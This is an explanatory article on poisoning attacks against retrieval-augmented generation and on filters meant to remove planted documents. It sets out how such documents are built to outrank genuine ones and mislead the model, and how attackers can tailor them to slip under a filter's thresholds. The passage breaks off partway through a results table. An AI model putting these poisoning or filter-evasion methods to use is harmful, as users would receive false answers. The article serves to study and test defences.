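# Adaptive attacks on filters that remove poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation, and how to test such filters

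## What are retrieval filters meant to stop?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question using relevant documents that the system fetches from a searchable collection, such as Wikipedia, a news archive or a company's files. These documents supplement the model's training, which has gaps and goes out of date. Operators can update the system by changing the collection instead of retraining the model, but anyone else who can write to the collection may also be able to steer the answers. A retrieval filter defends against this by examining the fetched documents and removing suspicious ones before the model writes its answer.

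### From question to answer

One test question in *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 study by Zou, Geng and colleagues, is who wrote the theme song for *Mission: Impossible*. The correct answer is Lalo Schifrin. The question comes from Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of real Google searches with a collection of 2,681,468 short Wikipedia texts.

Before any question arrives, a component called the retriever turns every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a question comes in, the retriever embeds it too and scores every document against it. One common score is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, whatever their length. Other systems use the dot product u·v, which also favors long embeddings. The retriever then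 passes on the k documents with the highest scores, called the top-k, and most of the experiments below use k = 5. The system puts these documents and the question into a single prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

The score reflects only how closely a document matches the question, and nothing in this process tests whether the document is true. An attacker may plant a document in the collection months before anyone asks the question. If it scores well enough, it takes one of the five places from a genuine document.

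Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, sort defences by whether they act at retrieval, at reranking, at generation, or afterwards, when investigators trace a bad answer to its source. A post-retrieval filter takes the top-k documents from the retriever and passes the model either a smaller set or the same set with some documents given less weight. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests five defences of this general kind and points out that all of them operate after the collection has been poisoned. The planted document stays in the collection, so the filter has to catch it every time the retriever fetches it.

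### Planting a false answer

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a target question and a false answer, for instance that John Williams wrote the theme. Each planted document must have an embedding close enough to the question's to rank in the top k, and it must make a model that reads it give the false answer. A document that only repeats the question meets just the first condition, and a persuasive false passage may meet just the second. Zou and colleagues therefore build each document from two parts, one for each condition. In the simpler version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses the question itself as the first part, since no other text is closer to it. A language model writes the second part.

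On NQ, the attack worked best when documents contained both the question and the false passage, producing the false answer 97% of the time. Documents containing only the question filled the top five but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Documents containing only the false passage produced it 69% of the time, because many of them never reached the top five. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the false passages ranked highly even without the question and produced the false answer every time.

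The full attack planted five documents per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million documents. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, it succeeded on 97% of 100 target questions from NQ, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, a benchmark of Bing searches. The simpler version's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models. Poisoned documents appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 non-target NQ questions and changed none of the answers, so an operator who spot-checked the system at random would probably notice nothing.

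Later re-tests found somewhat lower success rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured 62% on NQ and 81% on both HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, using the small model GPT-4o-mini both to write the false passages and to answer the questions. Much of the gap came from the model that wrote the passages, since success on NQ rose to between 79% and 85% when GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 wrote them. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, measured 79% when they reused the original poisoned documents with a different retriever and newer models.

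Five planted documents can fill the whole top five, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this is unrealistic. They checked 50 NQ questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant documents in the top five. PoisonedRAG can therefore outnumber the relevant documents, but planting so many takes more effort and raises the risk of discovery. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one document per question. It presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, which exploits language models' tendency to favour recent information. With one document per question, on NQ with GPT-4o-mini, the two variants of CorruptRAG succeeded on 97% and 95% of questions, compared with 69% for the simpler PoisonedRAG.

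Both attacks plant false claims. Prompt injection, a related threat, instead plants a command to give a certain answer, which the model then follows. It succeeded 85% of the time against an undefended system in the same one-document comparison, but commands look out of place in an encyclopaedia. When the CorruptRAG team used a language model as a detector, it caught 95% of the planted commands and cut their success rate to 6%. The same detector caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's documents, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the attack still succeeded on 92% to 94% of questions. Retrieval filters are meant to solve the harder problem of catching false claims, which have the same form as true ones.

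### What the attacker can do

Most studies share a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. As *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the attacker controls only the injected documents, not the user's question, the retriever, the model or the filter. The attacker knows the target question, the general type of retriever and the subject of the collection. Studies differ in how many documents the attacker can inject per question. PoisonedRAG allows several, while *ToxicRAG* (2026) and CorruptRAG allow one.

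Write access can be easy to get. Many collections draw on Wikipedia or the open web, where an attacker can edit pages or host new ones. An insider can also add files to a company's collection. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

An attacker who cannot change a component may still know how it works. PoisonedRAG has a second version for an attacker who can read the retriever's parameters, which is plausible because many retrievers can be downloaded publicly. Zou and colleagues justify this version by Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works. The same reasoning applies to the filter. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the filter and aimed at the property the filter relies on.

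### Measuring the attack and the filter

Suppose the retriever fetches five documents for the *Mission: Impossible* question and two of them are poisoned. The poison fraction, the share of the top-k documents that are poisoned, is 0.4. A filter then removes one poisoned document and one clean one. Its false positive rate, the share of clean documents it wrongly removes, is 1/3. Its false negative rate, the share of poisoned documents it lets through, is 1/2. The model receives the remaining three documents, one of them poisoned, so the filter has lowered the poison fraction only from 0.4 to 0.33.

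Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly when there is no attack. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, clean accuracy was 70% on NQ, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. Evaluating a filter requires both figures, because a filter that deleted every document would bring the ASR close to zero but leave the model to answer from memory, or not at all.

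A low ASR does not mean that a filter has restored the correct answers. In the 2025 benchmark, the undefended system under PoisonedRAG gave the attacker's answer on 62% of NQ questions, the correct answer on 27%, and neither on 11%. ASR also depends on how successes are counted. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the reply went on to correct it. For GPT-4 on NQ, this automatic count gave an ASR of 97%, while human judges put it at 92%.

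The poison fraction has a strong effect on ASR, but the attacker does not need a majority. Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents among the five, using the simpler version of their attack:

| Poisoned documents among five | Poison fraction | ASR on NQ | ASR on HotpotQA | ASR on MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
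| 4 | 0.8 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With two poisoned documents and three clean ones, the attack succeeded on about two thirds to three quarters of the questions. With one poisoned document, it succeeded on roughly half. An attack can therefore still often succeed when a filter misses a single poisoned document.

### Why the first defences did little

Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences against their own attack, PoisonedRAG. The first used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Garbled or machine-optimised text tends to have high perplexity, so a filter can discard any text above a threshold. But PoisonedRAG's false passages come from a language model and read fluently. Mohanty and colleagues report the detector's AUC in that experiment as 0.25 on NQ and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. AUC here is the probability that a randomly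 chosen poisoned document has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The poisoned documents therefore usually had lower perplexity than the clean ones.

The second defense was to reword the question before retrieval, since a paraphrase might not match a planted document that copies the original question. ASR still stayed between 79% and 93%, because embeddings capture meaning, which a paraphrase preserves. On NQ and MS-MARCO, fewer poisoned documents reached the top five, but enough did for the attack to usually succeed.

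Removing duplicates had no effect. The method compared hashes of the documents and deleted exact copies, but a language model asked for five passages on the same point writes five different ones.

Fetching more documents helped more than the other defenses. With k = 50 and five planted documents, the poison fraction falls to about 0.1. On HotpotQA, this cut the ASR from 99% to 41%, which is still high when only a tenth of the retrieved documents are poisoned. The ASR rose again when the attacker planted more documents. Longer prompts also cost more to run.

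The 2025 benchmark suggests that the supply of correct documents matters more than the number retrieved. Adding five correct documents per target question to the NQ collection cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 62% to 11%, and adding thirty cut it to 3%. The test favoured the defender, because each added document began with the target question and so competed for rank in the same way as the poison. An operator would have to know in advance which questions to protect. The stronger variant of CorruptRAG still reached an ASR of 50% with five added documents per question and 20% with thirty.

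Rerankers, which are already part of many production systems, have done better than some of these purpose-built defences. A reranker is a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate document and reorders the candidates before the answering model sees them. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two rerankers on clean data only. They also appended the question to every candidate, which cancelled the advantage of documents that copy it. On NQ, with Llama3-8B answering, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to between 32% and 35%, and CorruptRAG's from about 85% to between 3% and 27%, depending on the variant and the reranker. Clean accuracy also rose. But neither attack was designed with a reranker in mind. Yang and colleagues then wrote documents that a reranker would rank highly, and report that this attack works well even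 with a single planted document.

### Looking for a shared trait

Later filters rely on poisoned documents sharing a trait that clean ones lack and that a program can detect without knowing the right answer. Some compare the fetched documents with one another. TrustRAG, for example, first groups them by their embeddings. RAGSentinel passes each document, together with the question, through a separate language model and records how the document shifts that model's internal state. Clean documents should shift it in similar directions, so the filter discards the outliers. This method depends on fewer than half of the fetched documents being poisoned, because otherwise the poisoned ones would determine what counts as normal.

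Such a filter is harder to evade if the attack cannot work without the trait it detects. Perplexity checks and duplicate removal missed PoisonedRAG because it did not need awkward prose or identical copies. It does need to match the question and assert something false, and a filter that detected an unavoidable trace of either would be much harder to evade. Quan and colleagues argue that a false assertion leaves a trace in the model's internal state that rewording cannot erase. Their proof that the filter works assumes that this trace separates poisoned documents from clean ones, and they acknowledge that some false documents may not meet this assumption.

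## What makes an attack adaptive, and how often do studies use one?

Mohanty and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "adaptive" loosely, and they adopt the strict sense from earlier security research. In that sense, the attacker both knows the defence and targets the property it relies on. An attack that takes no account of the defence is static, however well it performs.

### Stronger or reworded attacks

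An attacker can strengthen an attack without aiming it at a defence. PoisonedRAG succeeded more often when a more capable model wrote its false passages, but that change would help against almost any system, with or without a filter. CorruptRAG got past a language-model detector about nine times in ten, yet its design does not target any weakness of the detector.

An attack that rewords its documents is adaptive only when the attacker knows what the filter measures and chooses wording that changes that measurement. An attacker without this knowledge who generates ten versions of a false passage may still get one past the filter by luck. Adapting can take very little effort. In TriShieldRAG, the adaptive attacker mainly stopped copying the question into each document, because one of the checks tested for the copy.

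Mohanty and colleagues also argue for tailoring the attack to each defence instead of drawing it from a standard set, because a defence can appear robust simply by being unusual. If every attack in a test is older than the filter, the filter may do well only because nobody has yet had a reason to disguise the trait it measures.

### What the attacker knows about the filter

Suppose a filter deletes every document whose cosine similarity to the question exceeds 0.9, on the theory that genuine documents rarely match a question so closely. An attacker who has read a description of the filter knows that copying the question is risky, but not how similar a document can be without being deleted. An attacker who also knows the threshold can aim just below 0.9. To check a draft against the threshold, the attacker needs the filter's embedding model too, because two models will usually assign different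 similarities to the same pair of texts. With both, the attacker can score any number of drafts in private and plant only one that passes.

An attacker who has none of this information may still be able to use the running system. The attacker plants a draft document, asks the target question, checks whether the false answer comes back, and revises the draft. This is slower, and each attempt leaves a document in the collection that the operator could find.

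Feedback of this kind can greatly change a test's result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, measured its effect in a related setting, where the attacker tries to extract private facts from the collection instead of planting false ones. Their defence blacked out any run of eight words that matched a protected document. The attacker could ask up to three questions, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies and redactions. With the model Qwen3-8B, the attacker had recovered 3% of the hidden facts after one question, 5% after two and 48% after three. A test limited to one question would have missed most of this leakage, though the figures are rough because the experiment used only 40 documents.

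Poisoning studies usually label an attacker "black-box" or "white-box" according to what the attacker knows about the retriever. In Mohanty and colleagues' version, a black-box attacker knows only the target question and can write to the collection, while a white-box attacker also has the retriever's embedding model and can calculate how each change of wording would affect a document's rank. Tran and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who can request embeddings from an online service but cannot see the model that produces them.

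None of these labels describes what the attacker knows about the filter. A white-box attacker may know every parameter of the retriever without knowing that a filter exists, so a white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive. The two kinds of knowledge overlap when a filter reuses the retriever's embeddings, because the attacker can then calculate some of what the filter will measure.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, recommend testing against an attacker who knows every detail of the defence that is not secret. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and the attacker would know the design, the thresholds and any publicly available embedding model.

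### The precedent in image recognition

The case for assuming such a well-informed attacker comes largely from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers proposed many ways to detect these images, usually by measuring a statistic that differed between altered and natural images. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten such detectors, and all ten failed once the attacker optimised the images against the statistic that the detector measured.

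Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Seven of them relied on making the gradient hard to use. Attacks on classifiers often follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. The defences left the classifier's underlying errors in place, and attacks built to work around the obstacle could find them. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences in 2020, even though the designers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Mohanty and colleagues recount this history and conclude that the attacker must know how the defence works and be free to change strategy in response.

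In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported a similar result for language models. They re-tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and adaptive attacks defeated most of them.

### Three conditions for a successful attack

An attacker who alters an image can hand it straight to the classifier. A planted document has further to go. The retriever must fetch it, the filter must let it through, and the model must then give the false answer. For a single planted document, the attack success rate is the product of three probabilities:

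ASR = P(fetched) × P(passes | fetched) × P(false answer | fetched and passes)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term covers only documents that the retriever fetched, and the third covers only those that also passed the filter. The formula assumes that the system would not give the false answer without the planted document. In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues nearly guaranteed this by using only questions for which the unattacked system did not give the attacker's answer. If the attacker plants several documents, the first term becomes the chance that the retriever fetches at least one, the second becomes the chance that at least one of those passes the filter, and the third depends on how many pass.

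To see how the terms interact, take 100 target questions with one planted document each, and a filter that removes documents resembling the question too closely. A static attacker copies the question into each document. The retriever fetches 90 of the documents, the filter passes 18 of those, and the model gives the false answer for 12 of the 18. An adaptive attacker writes documents that resemble the question less. The retriever now fetches only 60, but the filter passes 54, and the model gives the false answer for 27. If each document is equally persuasive with and without the filter, these invented figures give the following rates:

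| Attack | Fetched | Passes, if fetched | False answer, if it passes | ASR with filter | ASR without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 90% | 20% | 67% | 12% | 60% |
| Adaptive | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% | 30% |

The adaptive attack is half as effective as the static one against an undefended system, but more than twice as effective against the filter. Without the filter, an attacker would use the static attack and succeed 60% of the time. With it, the attacker would switch to the adaptive attack and succeed 27% of the time. The filter is easy to evade, but it still more than halves the ASR because evading it makes the attack less effective. An evaluator who tried only the static attack would overestimate the filter, concluding that it cuts the ASR from 60% to 12%. One who tried only the adaptive attack, with and without the filter, would underestimate it, concluding that it does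 almost nothing.

The probabilities must be conditional because the stages are not independent. In this example, if an evaluator gives all 100 planted documents directly to the filter, those that match the question poorly will pass easily and raise the pass rate, even though the retriever would never have fetched them. The last stage also depends on the filter. When a filter removes clean documents by mistake, a surviving poisoned document has fewer others to contradict it, so the model is more likely to repeat its claim.

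Results from Zhang and colleagues show attacks failing at different stages. Their retrieval score, F1, combines the share of fetched documents that are poisoned with the share of poisoned documents that the retriever fetches, and has a maximum of 1. On the original NQ collection with no defence, PoisonedRAG had an F1 of 0.96 and an attack success rate (ASR) of 62%. The retriever fetched nearly all the planted documents, so most of the failures occurred when the model read them but did not give the false answer.

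In the version of NQ with extra correct documents, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell to 11%, while the stronger CorruptRAG variant's fell only to 50%. The retriever fetched the two attacks' documents at similar rates, with F1 scores of 0.48 for PoisonedRAG and 0.40 for the CorruptRAG variant, so the documents differed mainly in how well they misled the model once retrieved.

Changing a document to evade a filter can weaken the attack at either of these stages. Resemblance to the question may look suspicious to a filter, but it also helps the document reach the top k. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the copied question from PoisonedRAG's documents and gave them ordinary titles, the ASR against an undefended system on NQ dropped from 79% to 56%. They did not change the false passages, so poorer retrieval probably explains much of the drop.

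Evading other filters can weaken an attack's effect on the answer. Some filters flag documents with an unusually large influence on the answer, so an attacker has to write a less influential document to avoid detection. Others flag groups of similar documents. The attacker can respond by planting one document instead of five, but with PoisonedRAG on NQ, a single poisoned document in the top five succeeded about half as often as five did.

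Tran and colleagues observe that effective poisoning is often less stealthy, because text that an attacker has optimised by computer may read unnaturally. Fluent passages from a language model, such as PoisonedRAG's, avoid this problem. How much effectiveness an attacker must give up to get past a filter therefore depends on the filter, and researchers can measure it only with an attack aimed at that filter.

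### How often researchers test this way

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed count so far. They searched three databases for papers up to 17 July 2026 and found 8,978 distinct records, of which 925 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. They obtained the full text of 824 and kept those that added some protection to a RAG system and measured the result, excluding papers that only presented an attack or a benchmark. This left 112 papers, and a check of 1,200 rejected records found six more, bringing the total to 118.

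Thirty-two trained annotators coded the papers. Two read each paper independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators sorted papers by what the main experiment measured, such as leaks of private text, unauthorised access or the integrity of answers. They also rated each paper's methods as low, some or high concern in eight areas. For the area "adaptive or robustness test", the two readers agreed 91.5% of the time before disagreements were settled.

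Liu and colleagues rated only 48 of the 118 papers (41%) as low concern for adaptive testing, which is consistent with the statement in their abstract that most evaluations use non-adaptive attacks. Among the 47 integrity papers, which include most of the work on poisoning filters, 51% were rated low concern, compared with about a third of the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the field's origins in adversarial machine learning, where the lessons from image classifiers are well known. They also found that 45% of the integrity papers document an adaptive attack among the ways their defence can fail.

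Even so, 51% is probably too high an estimate of the share of integrity papers that tried an attacker who knew the defence, because the category covers robustness tests in general. Liu and colleagues cite the white-box version of PoisonedRAG as an example of an adaptive attack. It caused a 2026 detector called CleanBase to miss up to about 96% of planted documents. But Zou and colleagues designed that attack in 2024 to target retrievers. Unless the CleanBase researchers redesigned it around their detector, it is a strong static attack in the sense used here.

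The survey separately counts papers by how the attacker interacts with the system. Only 11 of the 118 papers let the attacker ask several questions and adjust to the replies. Another 31 used a fixed series of questions, 51 allowed a single question and 25 allowed none. For poisoning, this count doesn't measure adaptiveness, because an attacker can study a published filter, write a document to get past it and plant that document without asking the system a question. Still, very few papers appear to have tested the trial-and-error approach.

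The proposed defence improved protection in 108 of the 118 papers (92%), had mixed results in nine, and made matters worse in one. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the problem is largely solved. They had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 papers and low concern in only one, because researchers almost always test their own defence against attacks they implemented themselves. These researchers have little incentive to search hard for a way around their defence, and the thirteen defences broken in 2020 suggest that even a sincere attempt may fail to find one.

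The annotators also rated 72 papers as high concern for statistical uncertainty because they gave a single figure with no confidence interval, repeated runs or statistical test. They rated 95% of papers as low concern for comparing the defence with alternatives and testing its parts. The typical paper therefore compares defences carefully, but under an attack that may not be adapted to any of them.

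Xu and colleagues are more critical, concluding that few defences have been tested against attackers who know about them. They name only two notable exceptions: RobustRAG, which answers from each document separately and comes with a mathematical guarantee, and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims against several sources. Their review covers 135 works published up to the end of April 2026, of which 64 are mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. They do not say how many defences they counted as tested against such attackers, and they ran no experiments.

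The two surveys' results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues ask specifically about attackers aware of the defence, while Liu and colleagues rate a broader kind of test. The selections also differ. Experts chose most of the 135 works from 552 eligible ones, whereas the 118 papers were all those that met the criteria. Individual cases support the stricter reading. Mohanty and colleagues point to two published detectors, FilterRAG and RevPRAG, whose evaluations include no attacker who adapts to the property they detect. FilterRAG relies on statistical differences between poisoned and clean passages, and RevPRAG relies on patterns in the model's internal activity.

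The missing tests matter because many filters rely on poisoned documents being unusual, poorly supported by other documents or otherwise easy to separate from clean ones. Xu and colleagues point out this reliance and note that recent attacks produce fluent documents that rank well and fit in with the rest of the collection. An attacker can write such documents without knowing which filter is in use, and one who does know can concentrate on the trait that the filter uses to detect poisoned documents.

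### What a fixed set of attacks can show

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues addresses the independence problem by testing other researchers' attacks and defences under common conditions. Earlier studies had used different target questions, which made their results hard to compare. The benchmark uses the same 100 questions for all attacks of a given type and averages results over five runs. Of its 13 attacks, seven are meant to make the system give an answer chosen by the attacker. The other six are meant to make it refuse to answer, three of them only when a question contains a trigger phrase.

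Zhang and colleagues ran these same 13 attacks against all seven defences and did not tailor any attack to a defence. Their summary of what each attacker knows covers the collection, the retriever, the language model and the target question, but has no entry for the defence. These are some of the success rates on NQ, with GPT-4o-mini answering:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
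|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 63% | 57% | 28% | 6% |
| CorruptRAG, first variant | 89% | 90% | 59% | 25% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, second variant | 88% | 89% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 94% | 42% | 28% | 3% |

AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the fetched documents with its own knowledge. TrustRAG applies a clustering filter, then has the model assess the remaining evidence. Under these five attacks, the system answered 68% to 72% of the questions correctly with TrustRAG and at most 27% without a defence.

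A fixed set of attacks gives firmer evidence against a defence than for it. The perplexity filter barely changed any of these success rates, so no adaptive attack is needed to show that it fails here. TrustRAG's low rates show that it stops a varied group of existing attacks, including two that are very effective against an undefended system, but not how it would fare against documents written to get past its clustering. Full knowledge of the retriever barely helped the white-box version of PoisonedRAG against TrustRAG (6% compared with 5%), as one would expect if the filter is the obstacle and the attack is not aimed at it.

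## How does a clustering filter decide what to remove, and what does it cost?

TrustRAG filters retrieved documents in two stages. The first, a clustering filter, deletes groups of documents that are too similar to one another. It is meant to stop attackers who plant several documents per question. In the second stage, the answering model compares the remaining documents with information from its training, which is meant to catch poisoned documents that the first stage misses.

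### Finding a suspicious group

PoisonedRAG's passages for a given question differ in wording but support the same false answer, so their embeddings lie close together. Genuine documents tend to vary more. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, latest version 2026) bases its filter on this difference.

The filter embeds each fetched document with a model called SimCSE, then divides the embeddings into two groups using K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with two points and assigns each embedding to the nearer one. It moves each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, reassigns the embeddings, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In doing so it tries to minimise the total squared distance between the embeddings and the average of their group:

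Σⱼ Σ_{x in group j} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here x is an embedding and μⱼ is the average of group j. Zhou and colleagues use two groups because more groups would split up the genuine documents and require extra rules to reunite them.

K-means returns two groups whether or not anyone has planted a document, so the filter has to decide whether either group is suspicious. One test measures how tight the group is, using the cosine similarity between its members, with a threshold of 0.85. The other measures how much wording the members share, using ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.25.

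ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L/(m + n). "The cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on a mat" share the sequence "the cat on mat", so their score is 8/12, or 0.67.

The paper gives both thresholds but no pseudocode for combining them. Its description implies that the filter deletes a group only if the group is tight and its members share a lot of wording. The word-overlap test is for cases where the attacker has planted only one document. K-means may group that document with clean ones, and deleting the whole group would lose useful evidence. Because a poisoned and a clean document share few word sequences, their ROUGE-L score is low and the filter keeps the group.

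This second test matters even when there is no attack. On NQ, the filter kept 85% of clean documents with the ROUGE-L test and 53% without it. The exact thresholds mattered much less. When Zhou and colleagues tried cosine thresholds from 0.80 to 0.90 and ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.20 to 0.30, the share of clean documents kept varied by at most 1.8%.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the retriever fetches five near-identical poisoned documents and three clean ones. In this invented example, the cosine similarity is 0.95 between any two poisoned documents, 0.60 between any two clean ones, and 0.50 between a poisoned document and a clean one.

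If all embeddings have length 1, a group of n documents with average similarity c adds (n − 1)(1 − c) to the total that K-means minimises. Separating the poisoned documents from the clean ones gives a total of 4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.00. Moving one clean document into the poisoned group raises the total to 1.40, and moving one poisoned document into the clean group raises it to 1.50, so K-means favours the split between poisoned and clean.

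The poisoned group's average similarity of 0.95 is above the 0.85 threshold. If its average ROUGE-L score is 0.50, it also exceeds the second threshold, and the filter deletes all five documents. The clean group's similarity of 0.60 is too low for deletion, so the model receives three clean documents.

Suppose the attacker plants only one document and the retriever fetches it with four clean ones. The planted document has no near-copies to form a tight group with, so the filter passes all five documents to the next stage.

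### Checking against the model's own knowledge

In the second stage, the answering model first writes a short passage about the question from memory. The prompt published with a longer version of the paper by Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) requires a passage of under 50 words, or "I don't know" if the model is unsure.

The model next reads this passage alongside the surviving documents. It groups those that agree and discards any that seem irrelevant, conflict with the rest or dictate an answer without supporting context. It then compares the consolidated documents with its own knowledge and bases its answer on whichever it rates more reliable.

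TrustRAG needs no training, but it calls the model three times per question instead of once. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the full system took 2.1 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary RAG, while clustering alone took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

### Results against static attacks

Zhou and colleagues tested the stages separately and together. These are their results for PoisonedRAG on NQ, with Llama-3.1-8B answering and five documents fetched:

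| Documents planted per question | ASR, no defence | ASR, clustering only | ASR, both stages | Accuracy, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

Clustering provides most of the protection when two or more documents are planted. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, clustering alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from above 90% to between 2% and 7% with two or three planted documents. With four, the ASR was higher, at 12% on HotpotQA and 18% on MS-MARCO. One possible reason is that K-means sometimes groups a poisoned document with the only clean one, so the poisoned document isn't deleted and there is little left to contradict it.

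Clustering does little against a single planted document, and most of the protection comes from the self-check. On NQ, the clustering stage's F1 score for detecting poisoned documents was 85 out of 100 with two planted documents and 3 with one. Zhou and colleagues tried three single-document attacks on three datasets with GPT-4o answering. Compared with no defence, clustering alone lowered the ASR in two of the nine cases, left it unchanged in three and raised it in four. Adding the self-check reduced it to between 1% and 8%. Across all three answering models, which also included Mistral-Nemo-12B, the full system's ASR under these attacks ranged from 1% to 18%.

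CorruptRAG plants only one document per question, so its low attack success rate against TrustRAG in the 2025 benchmark probably comes much more from the model's self-check than from the clustering filter. A system that ran only the clustering stage to save time would probably be less protected against this attack.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the planted documents less alike by varying their meaning, reasoning and style. With Mistral-Nemo-12B on NQ, the ASR was between 1% and 9%. This is a step towards an adaptive attack, since varied documents are harder to cluster, but they did not optimise the documents to get past the filter. They also measured the ASR with both stages running, so the self-check may have caught documents that the clustering missed.

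The filter also removes clean documents. Zhou and colleagues found that, without an attack, the first stage deleted 15% of clean documents on NQ, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO. Yet the full system was about as accurate as ordinary RAG or more so. With Llama-3.1-8B and no attack, accuracy rose from 71% to 82% on NQ, from 71% to 74% on HotpotQA and from 79% to 85% on MS-MARCO.

### Requiring a second reason to delete

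*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce these unnecessary deletions. It also begins with K-means, but removes a document only if a second filter flags it too.

The second filter uses a language model to list the people and things each document mentions, the relations between them and the document's apparent purpose, then arranges these into a graph. Si and colleagues argue that the correct answer in a genuine document usually has many connections to the surrounding facts, whereas a false claim tends to have few. A language model scores each graph from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the graphs of ten documents that the researchers checked by hand for each dataset. The filter flags documents with low scores.

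The clustering filter flags documents that lie too close to the centre of their group. (The paper's formula has the inequality the other way round, which would flag the outlying documents, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

Suppose, as an invented example, that clustering flags 15% of clean documents and 90% of poisoned ones, while the graph comparison flags 20% and 80%. If the two tests make mistakes independently, a combined filter that deletes only documents flagged by both will remove 3% of clean documents and 72% of poisoned ones. Requiring agreement spares more clean documents, but it lets a poisoned document through if it passes either test. SeCon-RAG relies on a later stage to catch those documents. In that stage, the model checks whether each document fits the question, the other documents and its own knowledge.

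Si and colleagues compared SeCon-RAG with TrustRAG using five models on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. With no attack, SeCon-RAG was more accurate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and its accuracy was 5.6 percentage points higher on average across all 15. At PoisonedRAG's lowest poisoning level, SeCon-RAG's attack success rate was equal or lower in every combination, and 3.2 points lower on average. At the highest level, neither system was consistently better.

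These accuracy gains do not show that SeCon-RAG preserves more useful documents. With a Mistral model on NQ, it also beat ordinary RAG by 14 points, even though ordinary RAG keeps every document, so much of the gain must come from the later stage. An ablation also suggests that stage is important. On HotpotQA under the heaviest poisoning, the ASR rose from 8% to 25% when Si and colleagues removed the first stage, and to 56% when they removed the later one.

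The extra checks take time. On NQ under the heaviest poisoning, SeCon-RAG took 1.06 minutes per batch of questions, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG. An operator would also have to find and verify reference documents for each new collection.

### When the model cannot know the answer

Deleting a document does little harm if the model learned the same information in training. In *CamoDocs*, a paper mainly about an attack on retrieval filters, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering when the model had not learned it. They ran TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark of questions about invented news events. Its creators released it encrypted to keep it out of training data, so a model has to find the answers in the retrieved articles.

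Jung and colleagues used 1,157 NeoQA questions for which the collection contained enough evidence, and 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. Llama-3.1-8B answered from five fetched documents, and nobody had planted anything:

| System | NeoQA: documents removed | NeoQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: documents removed | HotpotQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0% | 29.13% | 0% | 49.10% |
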